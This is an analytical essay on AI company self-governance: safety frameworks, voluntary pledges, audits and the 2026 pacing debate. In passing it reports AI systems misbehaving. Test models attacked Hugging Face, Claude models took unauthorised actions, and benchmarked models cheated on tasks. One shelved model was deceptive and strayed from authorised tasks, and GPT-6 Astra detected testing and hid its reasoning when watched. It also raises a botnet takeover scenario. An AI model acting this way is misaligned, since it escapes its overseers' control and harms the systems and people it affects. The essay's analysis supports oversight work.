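Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a company could have a perfectly careful leader and still lack the right to decide for everyone else. He rates six ways of governing AI against six standards from political theory, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. Legitimacy means that people subject to a decision get reasons they could accept, and accountability means that an independent body can demand explanations and impose consequences. Non-domination, an idea he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it.

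| How Rost rates each arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing |
| The EU's AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Strong | Adequate |

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, no outside body had the power to object or to demand a justification. Companies define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. A company's good intentions do not solve this problem, because the public still depends on the company keeping them, just as people under a benevolent dictator depend on the dictator staying benevolent.

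Rost credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required. He also warns that the ratings are his alone, and that six cases can't separate the effects of weak institutions from the effects of AI that its overseers struggle to understand. "Failing" may be slightly harsh, since customers can leave, injured people can sue, and legislatures can pass laws, as California did when it required companies to report serious incidents. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it can't help in the case of extinction, and a customer who cancels a subscription remains just as exposed to the risk. The table is also a warning for supporters of regulation, because Rost rated a law passed by an elected parliament "strained" on all three measures. He objects, among other things, that the EU relies heavily on companies assessing themselves.

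Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, applied a similar argument to Amodei days after the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay appeared. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but thinks that Amodei's commercial ambitions outweigh his fears, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that the proposals would extend practices Anthropic already follows to its competitors, and that Anthropic could revise them if they got in its way.

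Karpf's most detailed objection concerns embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

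Karpf is right about authority, because an evaluator whom the company can dismiss is in a weak position to deliver bad news. His point about pay is weaker than he suggests, since government inspectors would also earn less than engineers and could be just as tempted to take jobs at the companies. Anthropic's stock market listing is also weak evidence of how worried Amodei is, because someone who thinks a careful company must stay at the frontier also thinks it needs money. But the listing makes him answerable to shareholders, which makes it harder to decide to stop later.

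### Candour and inside knowledge

Defenders of the companies can reply that careful people admit to dangers. An executive who warns about extinction gives critics material and invites regulation, and could avoid both by staying quiet. If a company lost the right to govern itself because its leaders stated a p(doom) of 25%, executives would soon stop stating one, and the public would lose one of its few indications of what insiders believe. This seems to me a decisive objection to any rule that penalises the admission itself, but a much weaker objection to regulating every frontier developer regardless of what its leaders say.

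Insiders also know the technology best, because they see new capabilities and warning signs months before anyone else and make the design choices that determine how a model behaves. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave developers primary responsibility for dealing with most risks, which fits the principle in product liability that the people closest to the design should answer for it. But the experts also gave primary responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and the study concludes that voluntary action by developers alone is not enough.

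But how much risk to accept depends on values. A structural engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold 40 tonnes, but has no special right to decide how many deaths a town should accept for a cheaper one. Insiders also owe some of their advantage to companies' control over what outsiders can see, which disclosure requirements would reduce. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but as Rost points out, it can't compel a company to hand one over. Expertise is therefore a good reason to have insiders measure the risk and help design the safeguards, but not to let them choose the limit alone.

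### Do worried leaders run safer companies?

A third reply is that leaders who deny the danger may be worse than those who admit it. The AI Safety Index allows a rough test of this. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded the companies against absolute standards, from 4.3 (A+) to 0 (F). Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

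| Company | Overall grade and score | Existential safety | How its leaders talk about extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Among the most consistent in warning of it |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | Sometimes warn; Altman had grown more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | DeepMind's leaders warn regularly; Google's do not |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | Long played it down; more concerned since 2025 |
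| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | Chief executive signed a call to ban superintelligence |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | Rarely mention it |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Musk warns often; the company does not |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Chief executive rarely speaks in public |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Chief executive dismisses it |

(One line of the Index's text gives OpenAI a C+ instead of the C in its tables.)

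The pattern mostly supports the reply. The top three companies are run by the three chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Mistral came last, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor". But xAI failed even though Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai's chief executive backed the strictest policy of anyone in the table, yet his company has published no safety framework.

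The Index partly rewards companies for expressing concern. One indicator measures whether leaders warn the public about catastrophic risks, and another gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. Both belong to the information sharing area. Without that area, the letter grades for the other five average 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI, 1.80 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta, 0.62 for Alibaba Cloud, 0.48 for Z.ai, 0.34 for xAI, 0.14 for DeepSeek and 0 for Mistral. Only Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai change places, so these two indicators do not create the pattern. The reviewers' outlook could still affect the grades in other ways. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and a panel that takes extinction seriously may grade companies that do too more generously.

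Openness is a bigger confounder. The institute relies on public documents and a questionnaire, and it can't verify what companies report about themselves. The five companies that returned the questionnaire took the top five places. A secretive company with excellent safeguards would score badly, though open companies may also be safer. Chinese companies respond more to official rules and draft standards than to voluntary pledges, which makes them hard to compare with American ones. The three leaders also have far more money and staff for safety work than Mistral does. Nine companies are too few to separate all these causes.

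Testing the models directly avoids rewarding companies for what they say. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026 on how often AI systems cheat, meaning they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although other Google models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. Musk and Hassabis have both warned about AI for years, yet their companies' models were among those that cheated most. Cheating is only a small part of safety, but these results suggest that a leader's concern does not reliably predict how the company's models behave.

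Denying the risk is therefore a bad sign, but a company's concern about it is only slightly reassuring. The best company received only a C+ overall and a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. The reviewers called Anthropic's plan for reducing that risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### A different leader in the same job

Companies whose leaders think differently about the risk have behaved alike under pressure on one important point, which suggests that the leaders' attitude isn't the main problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's Amodei had been warning of a 25% chance of catastrophe, while Meta's leaders had spent years downplaying the danger. Some of the companies made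 their restraint depend on what competitors do, which suggests that competition influenced them more than any change in their views about the risk.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't depend on bad character either. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, note that a group could escape it by letting only its tallest member decide. The tallest person has no special judgment and can still be wrong, but the rule works because it stops the most optimistic member from deciding for everyone. They suggest a more practical rule, which is to defer to laws and other institutions that give the decision to a democratic body or to somebody with recognised authority.

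Accepting a serious risk therefore does not by itself disqualify a leader, and one who denied the risk would be less qualified. The stronger objection is to these leaders' position. They profit more than others from going ahead, their rivals may not wait, and nobody can overrule them on behalf of the people at risk. A more cautious person would probably do somewhat better in that position. But if Ruth became chief executive tomorrow, with her tolerance of one in a thousand, she would have the same investors and competitors, and she would still think that no company has the right to make the choice.

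## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The best-documented promises are those companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

The pledge has eight commitments. Companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

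Many of these promises are too vague to check as written, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One promise, for example, is "empowering trust and safety teams". To pass on this indicator, a company had to name such a team and show in its own documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both described making safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and letting their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

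The 16 companies scored 52% on average, according to the published version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Scores for securing model weights averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (An earlier version also gives 22.9% for that average, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

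A company that published nothing on an indicator scored zero, even if it was keeping the promise in private. This is harsh, since only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made these pledges publicly and say they support transparency, and that each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. Companies have a better reason for secrecy about weight security, where too much detail could help a thief. But at least one company had published evidence on every weight-security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

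In other places the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Not every zero reflects badly on the company, because some signatories hardly develop models of their own, and Meta was releasing its weights for anyone to download.

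The 52% means that on about half the points, companies gave the public no adequate evidence of having kept their promises, which doesn't prove that they broke them. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would surely have done that anyway to sell the models.

### The promise made in Seoul

The White House pledge did not oblige anyone to stop. In May 2024, companies made a stronger promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the number of signatories later reached 20. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below its own threshold.

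Publishing a framework is the part of this promise that is easiest to keep and to check, yet eight of the 20 companies had not published one, according to a 2025 count. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had none in June 2026.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge to assess the safety of models before release and to keep testing them afterwards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A July 2025 version also covered the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results, so an audit that counted only public evidence would give it no credit for these tests.

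### Frameworks without a number

The promise not to build a model above a threshold is only as strict as the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed frameworks, and both define their thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
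|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Highest acceptable probability | None | None |
| What the company aims for | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it does not promise this unconditionally | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
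| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | OpenAI's leaders, who can "approve or reject" their safety advisers' recommendations |
| Who else is involved | The board and a trust must also approve if the risk from rivals is a major reason to go ahead | A committee of the board oversees the decisions |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No promise to wait | It may lower its requirements, under certain conditions |

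Neither framework could settle an argument with someone like Ruth, who would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk. OpenAI requires stricter safeguards for a model that could help cause millions of deaths than for one that could help with smaller attacks, but it doesn't say how unlikely either disaster has to be. Two executives could follow the same policy in good faith while one accepted a 1% risk and the other a 0.01% risk.

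Grading risks in words doesn't solve this. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take this to mean a 5% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the catastrophe, which leaves a 2% risk. Another might take it to mean 0.5% and 80%, which leaves a 0.1% risk. Both readings fit the report's wording, but the first risk is twenty times the second.

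A decent argument for leaving the number out is that nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a company with a limit of one in a million could meet it by producing an estimate of one in two million. Other people can at least repeat a test of whether a model can design a pathogen. But capability thresholds only determine when a company takes precautions. At both companies, the leaders still decide whether those precautions are good enough.

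### What happened to Anthropic's pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels, the safeguards each required, and a commitment to pause if Anthropic reached a level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

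The first year went fairly well by Anthropic's own account. Anthropic (2026) lists four times that year when the company did not fully meet the policy's requirements. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests could have underestimated what a model could do because they left out basic techniques for getting its best performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024, a new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and replaced a required safety margin with a more general estimate. Anthropic's reason was that hurrying had made the tests worse, which is plausible. But the company relaxed its rules after falling slightly short of them, and it did not need anyone's permission to do so.

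Smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it had models at the level below. In May, it decided that one of its security standards did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed from version 3.0 its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision to remove the promise reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

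Anthropic defends the change with a version of the argument about careless rivals. It argues that if one developer stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also admits that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals continue, has not yet arisen.

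Anthropic still promises to wait in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

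Conditional promises like these make sense in a stag hunt, where each company will hold back if it is confident that the others will. But neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, although restraint matters most in this kind of race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

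The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word with this change, and that some of them no longer trust AI companies' safety commitments at all. In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly. But a promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anyone who joined Anthropic or argued against regulation because of the 2023 promise was relying on something the company could withdraw at any time.

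Anthropic also made this promise at Seoul, where it signed a commitment not to develop a model whose risk it cannot keep below its threshold. Its current policy allows it to go ahead at a high level of risk if the board and the trust accept that other companies' models pose the danger anyway. The policy is consistent with the commitment only if a company may set its threshold relative to its rivals' risk. The threshold would then rise whenever the industry became more dangerous, and the commitment would do little to limit risk.

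That November, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models", according to a filing for its stock market listing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with AI's own contribution to research as a substantial cause. Under the current policy, meeting it does not require a pause. Anthropic plans to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, run ambitious security projects, and have an outside expert review its reports. These measures are substantial, but they all allow development to continue while Anthropic carries them out.

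### OpenAI's rivals and the Astra test

OpenAI made its commitments depend partly on its rivals' behaviour ten months before Anthropic did. Its revised framework of April 2025 said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence about adjusting requirements soon drew criticism.

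These conditions are better than nothing, and having to announce an adjustment does constrain a company. But the check on overall risk gets easier to pass as rivals release more unprotected models. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a disastrous attack from 1% to 5%. A second might raise it only to 5.5%, since people who want to do harm can already use the first. The company releasing the second model, and later the company releasing a third, could honestly call the increase small.

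OpenAI's framework also comes close to promising to stop. It has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written that standard.

OpenAI had to act on the promise in August 2026, when it found that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its test models had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable models, which increases the computing power they need by roughly 20%. At the same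 time, it announced that it would rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and described the stronger safeguards the company would release it with. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise as written, and at some sacrifice. Under the framework, the company had to ask the right question about Astra, and its staff had a reason to stop work while they answered it. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged whether Astra's safeguards met it, and stood to profit from the release.

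### Who gets to test the models

Governments could check some of these judgments by testing models before release, but the UK's AI Security Institute can test a model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had not given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security organisations outside the United States, including the institute. Outlook India reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A British government spokesperson said the institute was still working with Anthropic on the safety of its models.

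American export controls are one possible explanation, since the US government had used them against Anthropic in June. They did not bar British testing in general, because OpenAI, also an American company, provided its model. Anthropic received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. It had also been one of only two companies credited in the White House audit with giving a government access, but that did not guarantee access two years later.

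Anthropic was much more open with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of its August report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

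### What the pledges changed

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to practices that hardly existed in early 2023. Companies now publish the capabilities that would worry them, test for those capabilities, and issue reports that outsiders can criticise. They have also copied one another. OpenAI's 2025 framework cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two of its types of safety report, and credits Meta's framework for part of its method of choosing which risks to track. This is better evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's stories about recruits, because it comes from a competitor. But the clauses about rivals show that companies can also converge on weaker commitments.

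Lawmakers have also copied the frameworks. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Requiring every large developer to publish a framework would have been much harder if nobody had written one. The laws now influence what companies publish as well. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI traces part of its approach to METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies.

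Public goals can also motivate a company to do things it might otherwise put off. Anthropic aimed to build a method that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October, nearly three months before its deadline. The company had described the result in advance as uncertain, so it had not simply promised something easy. However, it graded its own work and calls these goals "not hard commitments".

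That October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed what he saw as Anthropic's retreats, including the loss of its promise to pause and a newer legal compliance framework with no binding rules for models the company uses internally. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biological information aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these were real sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make sacrifices for safety while declining to bind itself to future ones. AI companies have continued to make joint promises, including in a White House accord in September 2026.

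### What the public can't see

Some of the most important failures don't appear in any framework or report until something goes wrong. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned this from the Preparedness Framework, and an audit of the company's documents the week before would have missed it too.

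A company can also publish a true statement that omits important information. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold applies. Zinner reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. A member of the public could reasonably have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

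When Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, it relied on forecasts of future models. METR lists such forecasts among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason for secrecy if the company was worried about a race. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers can't tell from the public documents which motive applies.

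Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewers will check, for instance, whether the right people approved a risk report, but not whether the approval was justified.

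## Can AI companies slow down without being forced to?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on Saturday 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs took nine hours to agree publicly that they should develop their models more slowly. No law required this, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both rejected a slowdown. Conditions for voluntary restraint were fairly good in autumn 2026, since the people running the companies said they wanted it. How much they achieved depends on what each company gave up, whether anyone outside could check, and whether rivals did the same.

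### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei prompted the agreement by publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* that day. In 2023 he had dismissed a pause because the models of the time could teach researchers so little. In a later essay he still called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026. The second is the attack by OpenAI's test models on Hugging Face in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

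By "pacing" he means that companies keep training models but take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, while outside evaluators confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
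3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that each side is complying.

Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, and that step doesn't slow anything down. It lets outsiders confirm that a company is keeping a promise about speed, and in September Anthropic had not made one. Three months earlier, the company had argued that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else, in a passage quoted by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

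Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had been discussing the same problem for weeks and would admit evaluators too. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. It also reports that Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to the standards body he had proposed in July. Of the three, only Altman seems to have committed his company to anything new that weekend.

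Altman also said that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because a listing would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. OpenAI may have given up very little by waiting. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff to expect a listing in 2027 at the earliest. The same article also reports that Anthropic rents a lot of data centre capacity from Musk, which gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei.

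The leaders endorsed a slower pace but did not adopt one, probably because each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The quote comes from a July letter by AI employees, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by the end of November. OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. This is the clearest case that autumn of one company matching another's step, and it supports Amodei's theory of a race to the top.

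A rival could also copy this step without falling behind. To let evaluators in, a company mostly has to give up some secrecy, and both companies seem to have been reluctant to do that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the access they have given but says that it falls short of what an employee gets, partly because even a company with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect. This is a serious limitation because the details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors but also important for judging whether those models are safe.

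Even limited access to a company can give the public new information. Anthropic let researchers from METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its August risk report, look at internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they published this weeks before Amodei's second essay. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had been speeding up, although its chief executive wanted to slow down. The researchers could not make the company slow down, because evaluators rely on other people to act on their findings.

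### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after deployment. They cover threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they should stop models from hacking other systems.
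2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody deals with the problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. An outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as it designed them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method, so the six companies could also pass audits of very different difficulty.

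The accord has no penalties, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Companies do not have to publish their auditors' findings. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, although the essay that put the subject on the front pages was about speed.

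The accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both promised more than two weeks earlier to use outside evaluators. xAI would have to change much more to comply, since reviewers for the AI Safety Index had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The accord will have achieved something that years of criticism did not if xAI now sets up such a team, brings in an auditor and gives a board committee real authority over both.

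There is little public evidence yet of whether that is happening. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but they don't appear to have published any by early December. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI fit the third layer, though both companies would presumably have admitted them anyway. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The other signatories may have acted without saying so, since they never promised to disclose what they do. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company is keeping the accord or ignoring it.

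### Delayed and shelved models

Some companies did give up time or sales during these months. The table compares the main steps that followed OpenAI's training pause in August.

| Step | What the company gave up | Who outside could check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paused some training (announced by 1 September) | The usual work of about 150 product engineers, and some new features | Apparently nobody | OpenAI had already paused some of its own training |
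| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A flagship release planned for October | Anyone could see that the model did not appear | Anthropic and Google kept releasing models |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model (autumn) | At least six weeks | Embedded evaluators, if they can see the schedule | Too early to say |
| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models (November) | Sales of those models | Customers | Too early to say |
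| Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (November) | Two weeks of the new model's help | Embedded evaluators, if they can see how staff use it | Too early to say |

Anthropic took the first of these steps after its models took unauthorised actions during a test in which they ran without their normal cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than companies slowing down whenever they saw fit.

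OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a company will hold back a finished product. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to seven weeks after it had planned to have a new flagship out. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's December tests, which suggests that the extra time was useful, although nobody has published a comparable figure for the shelved model.

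OpenAI was less cautious with the original GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model knows it is being tested, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. In these two cases, a clearly bad result stopped a release but an inconclusive one did not. That policy is worrying because more results will be inconclusive as models get better at recognising tests.

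Rivals did not wait for OpenAI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Hassabis had endorsed the slowdown. These releases are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they look, because the companies had probably trained most of the models before September, so a decision to slow down would take months to affect releases.

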